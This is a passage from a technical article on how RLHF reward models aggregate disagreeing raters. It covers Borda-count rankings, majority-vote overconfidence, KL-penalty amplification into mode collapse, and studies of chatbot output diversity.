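so about 64.8% of the merged labels favour the river. A reward model that treats the prompts alike learns this rate, and its score gap is ln(0.648 / 0.352) = 0.610. Larger panels widen the gap further.

| Raters per panel | Merged labels favouring the river | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.405 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 0.610 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0.766 |
| 25 | 84.6% | 1.705 |

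The model in the last row correctly predicts what a panel of 25 would decide, but it greatly overstates the chance that any one person prefers the river. Hiring more raters per pair therefore makes this error worse if developers keep only the majority's choice. Tao and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted to the same merged labels doesn't correct the error.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a general version of this result for a simple linear classifier. Scores fitted to majority labels are too large by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters, while scores fitted to all the labels converge on the right size. In the table, going from five raters to 25 likewise multiplies the gap by 2.2, which is about √5.

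Cheng and colleagues also found an advantage to majority voting when the assumed formula for how raters make mistakes is wrong. Majority labels still identify the better option more reliably as panels grow, whereas a model fitted to all the labels stops improving with extra raters. But their raters all share one standard and differ only through noise, so the advantage applies to finding an answer that everyone would accept on reflection, such as whether a program has a bug, and not to choosing between groups with different tastes.

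Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for such overconfidence in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained three versions of BERT, a small language model, including one on majority labels and one on vote shares. They then examined posts on which the annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive". When a version's prediction differed from the majority label, its average confidence in that prediction was 0.710 after training on majority labels and 0.648 after training on vote shares. Both versions were far too confident, since at most one of the three annotators had chosen the predicted label.

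The third version had a separate output for each of 106 annotators. Its confidence on such errors was only 0.495, but averaging many differing outputs tends to lower confidence on any post, and this version was also less accurate on the split posts. Comparing the first two versions gives a fairer estimate of the effect of merging, because they differ only in how the researchers trained them on the votes. Merging raised confidence by about six points and left overall accuracy unchanged at 69.1%. Muhumuza and colleagues tested text classifiers, not reward models.

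### What the reward model is not told

Keeping every vote avoids this inflation but still leaves out why people voted as they did. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not given to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, which criterion the instructions named, and whether the rater was paying attention. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on this work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) gives the example of rating summaries. Developers assume a rater's choice depends only on the quality of the summary, when it may depend on facts about the rater that the model never receives.

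In their formal model, u(y, z) is the utility of response y in hidden context z, or how much the response is worth to that rater in that situation. A rater picks whichever response has the higher utility. The vote share of A over B is the share of contexts in which u(A, z) exceeds u(B, z), counting ties as half. The size of the difference doesn't affect the vote share, so a rater who slightly prefers A and one who badly needs A each contribute one vote.

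They demonstrated the effect of hidden context with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between pairs of responses. One part records which response was more helpful, and the other records which was less harmful. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt would not indicate which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. A model trained only on harmlessness did so for 3.7%, but it could not distinguish helpful answers to ordinary questions from unhelpful ones. A model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1%.

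Almost any way of averaging two criteria would give a result between the two extremes, so the exact rule by which the scores combine them comes from the mathematics, not from this experiment.

### The scores follow a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score. Here, a response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the responses it could be compared with.

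The proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, a small change in any one response's score makes no difference. For a response y, this condition works out as

average over x of σ(r(y) − r(x)) = average over x of P(y preferred to x)

where x runs over the responses that y could face. The right side is y's Borda count, and the left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y. Since σ is an increasing function, a response with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts must put the responses in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

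The fit has to match only each response's average win rate, not the vote on each pair. An example adapted from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the difference, using three metaphors. The daring metaphor has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. The plain one has a value of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the other 10%, who are among those who value the daring one at 0. The dull one has a value of 2 for everyone. Each cell below gives the share of raters who prefer the metaphor in that row, and a metaphor counts as 50% against itself.

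| Metaphor | Against daring | Against plain | Against dull | Borda count | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daring | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 6.0 |
| Plain | 40% | 50% | 90% | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| Dull | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.33 | 2.0 |

Most raters prefer the daring metaphor to each of the other two, and it has by far the highest average utility. But the plain one gets the highest score because it beats the dull one by such a wide margin. With the dull metaphor's score set to 0, the fitted scores are 1.17 for plain and 1.03 for daring. Although no votes were merged or lost, the model therefore predicts that 46% of raters prefer daring to plain, when 60% do.

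The same holds for direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that the higher a response's Borda count, the more this method raises its probability relative to the starting model. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out more generally that a loss function acts as a rule for combining preferences even when developers did not intend to choose one.

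The theorem rests on three idealised assumptions: data is unlimited, all pairs are equally likely to be compared, and every response can take any score independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues show that other sampling patterns only change the average in the Borda count. The third assumption is the least realistic, because a typical response appears in only one comparison and the network has to infer its score from similar text.

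Without that freedom, a reward model can even contradict a unanimous vote. Suppose its score depends only on length and must rise or fall steadily with the number of words. Every rater prefers a 50-word answer to a 100-word one, but prefers a 400-word answer to both. The best fit makes the score rise with length, because that gets both comparisons with the 400-word answer right, but it also ranks the 100-word answer above the 50-word one. Real networks are far more flexible, but Halpern and colleagues report that researchers have shown similar failures in richer models. The Borda theorem therefore describes the target of the fitting procedure, which an actual reward model only approximates.

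### When the scores match average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda counts and average utilities give the same ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently for each response. That condition is plausible when the variation comes from careless mistakes, but it fails when some responses divide people much more than others.

Their example of such a failure is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Say that 80% of the students who give feedback come from high-income families. Reading about the grant costs each of them 1 unit of utility, because it takes up space in the answer, while each low-income student gains 10. The average effect is

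0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

Mentioning the grant is better for students on average, but 80% of them prefer the answer that leaves it out. The reward model therefore scores the answer that mentions it 1.386 lower, and RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. Researchers use the term "distortion" for the worst-case loss in average benefit.

The votes alone could not have revealed the mistake. If low-income students gained only 3 units, the vote would still be 80–20, but the average effect would be −0.2 and leaving out the grant would be the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same idea to prove that no method can always identify the response with the higher average value from votes alone. In one population, half the raters value response B 3 units more than response A and half value it 1 unit less, for an average difference of +1. In another, half value it 1 unit more and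 half value it 3 units less, for an average difference of −1. The vote splits evenly in both populations, so any method that sees only the votes must rank the responses incorrectly for at least one of them.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with a stronger preference picks the same response more consistently, so consistency gives some information about the strength of a preference. But it barely changes once the preference is strong. A rater for whom one response is worth 5 units more picks it 99.3% of the time, and doubling the difference to 10 raises this only to 99.995%. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with two such raters and two responses, an estimate of the average utilities can be wrong by any amount, even with unlimited data.

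These proofs apply when the only data is comparisons from anonymous raters. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to identify the different types of rater. Ratings are another option, since a model trained on them learns their average. That works only if people use the scale the same way, but two people who like a response equally may rate it 5 and 3.

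Average utility isn't obviously the right goal either. A small group with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. Counting votes gives each person the same influence and doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss. The case against a Borda count is strongest when the stakes are clearly unequal, as with the grant.

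### Two camps on a line

In one example, the possible responses are spaced evenly along a line from −1 to +1, which might represent the tone of a reply, from strictly formal to very casual. Sixty per cent of raters want +1 and 40% want −1. A response's utility to a rater is minus its squared distance from what that rater wants.

Siththaranjan and colleagues provide a convenient way to calculate the Borda count: find the fraction of responses that each rater ranks below y, and average it over raters. A rater who wants +1 ranks every response to the left of y below it, which is a fraction (1 + y)/2 of the line. For a rater who wants −1, the fraction is (1 − y)/2. The Borda count is therefore

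0.6 × (1 + y)/2 + 0.4 × (1 − y)/2 = 0.5 + 0.1y

and the average utility is

−0.6 × (1 − y)² − 0.4 × (1 + y)² = −(y² − 0.4y + 1)

| Response | Borda count | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.40 | −2.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | −0.96 |
| +1 | 0.60 | −1.60 |

The Borda count rises all the way to +1, so the majority's favourite gets the highest score. Average utility peaks at 0.2, a compromise slightly on the majority's side.

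The fitted scores also predict the wrong vote split for individual pairs. For any two responses, 60% of raters prefer the one further right, however close they are. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this, because the small score differences between neighbours add up to a large one between the two ends. It predicts that about 69% of raters will prefer the response further right when the two are at opposite ends, and close to 50% when they are neighbours.

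If the camps are equal in size, every response has a Borda count of 0.5, so the reward model gives all responses the same score even when their average utilities differ. For example, a response at 0 has a utility of −1 for every rater, while a response at +1 has a utility of 0 for half of them and −4 for the other half, an average of −2.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring compromises over responses that divide people, which it does in some populations. Shirali and colleagues give a case with three equal groups, in which one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones and one slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary gets the highest Borda count even though its average utility is the lowest. If raters always picked the summary they preferred, the medium one would win two-thirds of the votes against either alternative. On the line, where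 nobody ranks the middle first, a compromise gains nothing from being everyone's second choice.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that a divisive response can score far below one with almost the same average utility. They numbered responses from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it was worth twice its number to half the raters and nothing to the rest, so average utility kept rising smoothly to 1. The Borda count, however, drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8. They trained a network on simulated comparisons, and its scores closely followed the Borda count, including the drop.

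### Several peaks, but no spread

A model with one score per response can favour more than one kind of answer. The line example shows this once it includes responses that are too extreme for everybody. If the line runs from −2 to +2 and the two camps stay at −1 and +1, the Borda count is 0.70 at +1, falls to 0.50 at 0, and rises again to 0.55 at −1. Both camps' favourites are peaks because each now beats many responses that both camps dislike. Average utility still has its single peak at 0.2.

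In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on simulated preferences with two peaks. They started from a distribution over numbers, with 40% of the probability in a narrow peak near −2.5 and the rest in a broader peak near 2.5. They then simulated 32,768 comparisons in which the chance of choosing A over B was A's probability density divided by the sum of A's and B's densities. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score equal to the logarithm of the density. The reward model trained on these choices reproduced both peaks.

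Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a single annotator whose choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and they warn that the method could work poorly for a population with diverse viewpoints. But their result shows that a single score per response can represent two separate kinds of good answer.

A single score always loses the spread of opinion about each response. For example, the mediocre and divisive responses tied when the camps were equal. Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by predicting a distribution of scores for each response.

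### Majorities that go in a circle

Votes can also form a pattern that no set of scores can match. Add a third metaphor, time as a thief, and divide the raters into three equal groups with these rankings:

- river, weaver, thief
- weaver, thief, river
- thief, river, weaver

Two-thirds of raters prefer the river to the weaver, two-thirds prefer the weaver to the thief, and two-thirds prefer the thief to the river. Each rater has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because the river would have to score higher than the weaver, the weaver higher than the thief, and the thief higher than the river.

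All three metaphors have a Borda count of 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. A score gap of zero can therefore occur with a two-to-one majority as well as with an even split.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if no vote is tied, a set of scores can agree with every majority if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycles. When they randomly chose the share of raters holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle. The probability of at least one cycle quickly approaches 100% as the number of responses grows.

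The second result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. It assumes either that all rankings are equally likely or that the responses' appeal varies only within fixed limits, which means a long list must contain many responses of nearly equal appeal. A single cycle anywhere in the list is enough to satisfy the theorem. The theorem doesn't show how many comparisons a reward model would get wrong, or whether raters would care much about those errors.

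The absence of cycles doesn't guarantee a good fit either. The votes on the daring, plain and dull metaphors contain no cycle, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 respectively would agree with every majority, but Bradley-Terry fitting still puts the plain metaphor first.

### The result depends on what else is compared

A Borda count averages over opponents, so a response's rank can change when its opponents do. The plain metaphor ranks first because it wins 90% of its comparisons with the dull one. If the other two metaphors are equally common, plain ranks first when the dull metaphor makes up more than a quarter of the responses in the comparisons, and daring ranks first when the dull metaphor makes up less. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, so collecting more votes would not determine which response should rank first.

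When two responses are nearly tied, much smaller changes can reverse their order. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two responses split the vote almost evenly, and raising a third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses their order. They also analysed a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the possible answers as the responses to rank and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each one. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first when all answers were equally common as opponents, but a different answer came first after a moderate change in that mix. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. The utilities were inferred from people's answers to one question, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it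 occurs.

For chatbots, the mix of responses in a dataset depends largely on the language models that generate them. Language models tend to repeat themselves, so a dataset may contain many near-copies of one answer and few of another. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-copies can substantially change the scores that standard fitting gives to other responses. They confirm the effect in an experiment where language models both wrote and judged the answers to one prompt. They propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others, which requires developers to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

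Merging votes changes the ranking rule as well as the size of the gaps. Halpern and colleagues point out that if developers replace each vote with the majority's choice, the fitted model ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win (the Copeland rule). The daring metaphor wins both of its head-to-head votes and moves into first place. With small panels, the winner depends on the number of raters, even when they are drawn from the same population. If three raters judge each pair, the merged labels give plain a Borda count of 0.61 and daring 0.60. With five raters, plain has 0.60 and daring 0.62.

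### Why raters might misreport

A rater can sometimes help a favourite response by lying about two others. In the example of the three metaphors, 60% of raters rank daring first, plain second and dull third. When everyone is honest, plain gets the highest score. If 11 of every 100 raters, all of them supporters of the daring metaphor, falsely claim to prefer dull to plain but leave their votes on daring unchanged, plain's share of the vote against dull falls from 90% to 79%. Its Borda count then drops from 0.600 to 0.563, and daring takes first place with 0.567.

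Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count has long been known to have this weakness, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists strategic reporting as one consequence of pooling raters with different preferences. The argument comes from voting theory, not from observed manipulation. Paid annotators who see one random pair at a time have little reason to lie and can rarely tell which lie would help. Users who rate a public chatbot's answers on a political issue have a stronger motive, and an organised group could learn which answers compete with the one they favour.

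## How training turns a small lead into a near-certain answer

A reward model that scores the river metaphor 0.405 above the weaver metaphor correctly represents a 60–40 vote for the river. A chatbot trained on that score can still choose the river 98% of the time, because the training objective depends on the chatbot's average score and doesn't require its answers to match the vote split.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

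The standard objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. Xiao and colleagues give a short proof of which policy maximises it. For a given prompt, let

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

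β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Z cancels out when two responses are compared. If the reward model is correctly fitted, e raised to the score gap equals the odds in the vote, so

final odds = starting odds × (vote odds)^(1/β)

The vote odds for the river are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. The table gives the leader's final probability when the starting model is equally likely to give either response.

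| Leader's vote share | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 69.0% |
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.2% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

Every row assumes a perfectly calibrated reward model. The policy still becomes lopsided because the penalty for certainty is small. With β at 0.1 and the weaver's score set to 0, a policy that copied the 60–40 vote would get 0.241 on the objective. The best policy would get 0.338, and one that always chose the river would get 0.336.

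β matters only relative to the size of the scores, since halving β has the same effect as doubling every score. Earlier errors that widen the gap between scores therefore make the final probabilities more extreme. If the developer had kept only the majority choice from each five-person panel, the gap would be 0.766, and the river's final probability at a β of 0.1 would be 99.95%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β could correct a badly scaled reward model, but an overconfident one would need a β above 1.

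*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as updating a prior belief, the starting model, on evidence, the reward. On this view, with β at 0.1, one 60–40 vote counts as ten independent observations that each favour the river by 1.5 to 1. That makes sense if raters are judging a fact, such as whether a program has a bug, and sometimes get it wrong, but not if 40% of them simply prefer the weaver.

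*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, meaning that every response the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. That guarantee doesn't help the minority much. At a β of 0.1, someone who asked for a metaphor 50 times would see the weaver less than once on average.

### How the starting model's habits survive

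Starting models rarely give two answers equally often. Suppose 60% of raters still prefer the river metaphor, but the starting model gives one metaphor 80% of the time and the other 20%.

| Starting probability of the river | Final probability, β = 1 | Final probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.7% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 93.5% |

At a β of 1, the starting model's bias can outweigh the majority vote, while at 0.1, the majority's choice gets almost all the probability. If the starting model favours the river, no value of β brings the final probability down to 60%. If it favours the weaver, a β of 0.226 does, but that value would be wrong for other pairs.

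Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the policy virtually ignores a minority's preference. They prove that replacing the KL divergence with other measures in the same family doesn't remove the starting model's influence. Stopping training early can reduce the bias, but the policy is still moving towards a biased target.

The researchers generated pairs of responses with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. These starting models nearly always gave one response in a pair far more probability than the other, while the reward models' predictions were spread much more evenly. The researchers suggest that length may be the reason. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each additional token lowers it. If each token had a probability of 0.5, a response ten tokens longer would be about a thousand times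 less likely.

The finding is less alarming than it looks because any exact wording of a long answer is improbable, even if the model often gives that kind of answer. A chatbot could choose rivers and weavers equally often and still give a particular river sentence a thousand times the probability of a particular weaver sentence.

### Replacing the penalty with an entropy term

Xiao and colleagues then worked out which extra term would make the best policy reproduce the reward model's preferences. Apart from additions that don't affect the result, the only one that works is −ln π(y). Its average is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The objective becomes

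maximise E[r(x, y) − ln π(y)]

and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r(y)). For the two metaphors, that is 1.5 for the river and 1 for the weaver, or 60% and 40%. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. Whether a chatbot ought to match vote shares is a separate question.

The method failed when applied to all possible text. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B's text was about 2,344 after this training and about 7 after standard RLHF. One sample from Llama-2-7B degenerated into the word "thank" repeated. This is probably because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones. If a meaningless string scores 10 points below the river, it is 1/22,026 as likely as the river, but a million such strings are together about 45 times as likely as the river.

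The researchers therefore applied the entropy term only to text that the starting model considered reasonably likely, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. They measured the average divergence between the policy's preferences over pairs of responses and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. The table shows the result for the best probability threshold they tried.

| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Preference matching |
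|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

Xiao and colleagues highlight reductions in divergence of 29% (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 41% (from 1.16 to 0.68). But even the improved policies are far from a match. Assuming natural logarithms, a policy that always gave the majority's answer on a 60–40 pair would have a divergence of only 0.51.

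The 41% improvement also has little to do with vote shares. In these experiments, the target was the reward divided by β, so a response with 60% of the vote had a target of 98.3% at a β of 0.1. By the researchers' entropy measure, the preference-matching models were less varied than the standard ones (0.79 versus 1.05 for Llama-2-7B at a β of 1). These early results on small models show that the method can change a policy's preferences in the intended direction, but not that it makes a chatbot's answers more diverse.

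Preference matching also has a problem when one kind of answer has many wordings. It applies to individual responses, so one river sentence alongside ten equally good weaver sentences would get 1.5 shares out of 11.5, or 13%. A developer who wanted 60% of answers to be about rivers would have to group the wordings first.

### Direct preference optimisation, best-of-n and GRPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same best policy as RLHF but uses the formula in reverse, treating β times the change in a response's log probability as its score. If the dataset contains all ten votes on the metaphors, the loss is lowest when the log odds of the river have risen by 0.405/β, which again gives 98.3% at a β of 0.1. If it contains only "river beats weaver", the loss keeps falling as the river's probability approaches 100%.

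Best-of-n selection needs no further training. The chatbot writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If all rivers score above all weavers and the chatbot writes each half the time, a weaver is chosen only when all n responses are weavers, so the probability of a river is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. That is 93.8% for four responses and 98.4% for six. The size of the lead makes no difference, so a 51% vote has the same effect as a 90% vote. In practice, scores vary with the wording, so an especially good weaver can beat several ordinary rivers.

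Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has the policy write several responses to each prompt, then subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. In its original form, it also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a group is half rivers and half weavers. The adjusted scores are +1 and −1 whether the gap between the two is 0.405 or 0.04. The division therefore removes the difference between a narrow majority and a large one, unless other variation among the responses makes the standard deviation larger.

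Some developers also leave out the KL penalty, in which case a response with a lasting lead keeps gaining probability for as long as training continues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average score creates the pressure towards one answer, and that the penalty only opposes it. Its proposed remedy is to divide each reward by the response's current probability, so that the policy gives answers in proportion to their rewards. To get a 60–40 split, a developer would have to supply rewards in the ratio 60 to 40 instead of the Bradley-Terry scores.

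### Whether the objective is designed to collapse

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether training favors a single peak or covers several depends more on the strength of the KL penalty and the sizes of the rewards than on the form of KL divergence used. Many researchers believe that reverse KL, the form in the standard objective, seeks out a single peak and that forward KL covers several, but this intuition doesn't carry over reliably to reinforcement learning.

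GX-Chen and colleagues base their argument on two consequences of the formula. First, when β is low, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At their example value of 0.001, even a 51% vote produces near certainty. Second, if two responses have equal rewards, their odds stay where the starting model put them, whatever the value of β. A starting model that favours the river by 80 to 20 will still do so after training if raters are evenly split.

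The title is too strong if taken literally. With a β of 1, a calibrated reward model and an even starting point, the best policy keeps the 60–40 split. The abstract limits the claim to common settings such as weak penalties and equal rewards, where it follows directly from the mathematics. A low-diversity policy can therefore mean that training worked as specified, in which case a better optimisation algorithm would not fix it.

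GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that training produces several answers. Two responses end up equally likely when r(y) + β ln π₀(y) is the same for both. If the river and weaver have equal rewards, β is 0.1, and the starting model favours the river by 80 to 20, then adding 0.139 to the weaver's reward makes them equally likely. Their method, MARA, makes this kind of adjustment for every response that counts as good. They report greater diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. For the metaphors, however, MARA would produce a 50–50 split rather than a 60–40 one, and someone would have to decide which responses are good enough to include.

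### Whether raters prefer typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a different cause, which would operate even with a perfect reward model. People tend to like what is familiar and easy to read, so raters may favour typical text whether or not it is better. The paper models the reward as

r(y) = true usefulness + α ln π₀(y)

plus noise, where the starting model's probability stands for how typical a response is. When responses are equally useful, putting this reward into the formula for the best policy raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α then makes common answers more common still.

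To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which both responses had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to rate a response as more helpful when a language model assigned it a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, both ±0.07.

These estimates are good evidence of an association, but probable text may also be clearer or better organised, even when responses are rated equally correct. The effect on the policy is also much smaller than the formula seems to imply. An α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 give an exponent of 6.7, which would turn starting odds of 4 to 1 into about 10,800 to 1. But the researchers estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. Correcting for this with two 100-token responses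 lowers the exponent to 1.057 and the final odds to about 4.3 to 1.

The paper's remedy is to ask for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing tests, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by an automatic measure. People also rated how different the two responses in a pair were, on a scale from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average rose from 1.83 with the ordinary prompt to 2.93 when the prompt simply asked for a list, and to 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so asking for probabilities made more difference than it did for jokes.

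The model can therefore still give the less typical answers, even if it seldom does when asked for just one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar gap. When a prompt called for an even choice among several options, models gave the same option in over 94% of calls. On some prompts, the odds of a model choosing its favourite over the alternative exceeded a million to one. Raters' tastes can hardly explain a strong preference among options that are supposed to be equally likely, and the paper attributes the problem more broadly to training models to follow instructions.

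### Repetition within and between chatbots

*Artificial Hivemind* measured how repetitive finished chatbots are. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the responses to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the 50 responses was above 0.8.

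They used a sampling temperature of 1. A setting designed for variety, with a temperature of 2 and a filter that removes improbable tokens, made responses somewhat more varied, but 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. In the two-answer example, undoing the amplification from 60% to 98.3% would take a temperature of 10, and chatbots typically become incoherent at much lower temperatures.

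Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in product descriptions.

For comparison, random pairs of responses to different requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. This gives a sense of the scale, but responses to the same request would be more similar anyway because they share a subject. A better comparison would be 50 people's answers to each request.

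Jiang and colleagues did not identify the cause of the repetition. They mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, and note that developers keep training details private. Amplification by the KL objective could explain why one chatbot repeats itself, but not why chatbots from different companies choose the same answer, unless their starting models or their raters' preferences are also similar.

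### Diversity after each stage of training

Some developers publish their models after every training stage, so researchers can see which stages reduce diversity. Before any preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks with the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 and measured the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

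| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think learned to reason from examples written by two other language models. Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a broader set of sources, which restored some of the lost diversity. Both versions went through the same three stages, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect when diversity falls. They say DPO had a small effect on Think because little diversity was left to remove.

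They attribute DPO's narrowing to the peak-seeking form of its KL divergence, the intuition that GX-Chen and colleagues dispute. Either way, the experiment doesn't test what happens to contested human votes. GPT models labelled some of the DPO pairs, and the reinforcement learning stage used automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty. Such rewards don't favour one correct answer over another when all correct answers earn the same amount, which may be why that stage changed diversity so little.

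Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss among all answers with the loss among correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but under 10% remained on one programming test. For creative writing, diversity fell by 63%, yet an LLM judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's over 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity on that task, but the judge preferred its stories in only about half of the comparisons.

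Other studies disagree about which stage matters most:

- Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured how surprising a language model finds a response after reading nine others to the same prompt. For the older OLMo-2-7B, their diversity score was 0.481 before training, 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the total fall.
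- *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu with the opposite result, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.
- *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage with the largest fall varies between model families, and that some models are more varied than the human data they should match.

Part of the fall in diversity at supervised fine-tuning is probably desirable. A pretrained model often continues a prompt instead of answering it, and its digressions count as diversity. Khoriaty and colleagues also used a chat format for the trained models but not for the original one.

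### Pretraining, examples and synthetic data

Pretraining on internet text may well explain which answer a model repeats. "Time is a river" is a familiar phrase, so any two models pretrained on similar text will probably favour it, and later training would push both towards it. Pretraining is unlikely to explain the repetition itself, since models' answers are much more varied before the later stages of training.

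The examples used in later training can have a very specific effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Disagreement among raters isn't needed to explain a habit like that.

Synthetic data (text written by language models) could make such habits spread and grow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated this with simple statistical distributions. In each round, the previous round's model generated new data, and a filter selected which samples to keep. When the selected samples replaced the old data, a small second peak in the distribution disappeared in runs with 100 or 300 samples and almost disappeared with 500. The peak shrank but survived when the selected samples were added to the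 old data instead. A filter that favours rivers could therefore gradually remove weavers from the training data, although language models are far more complex than these simulations.

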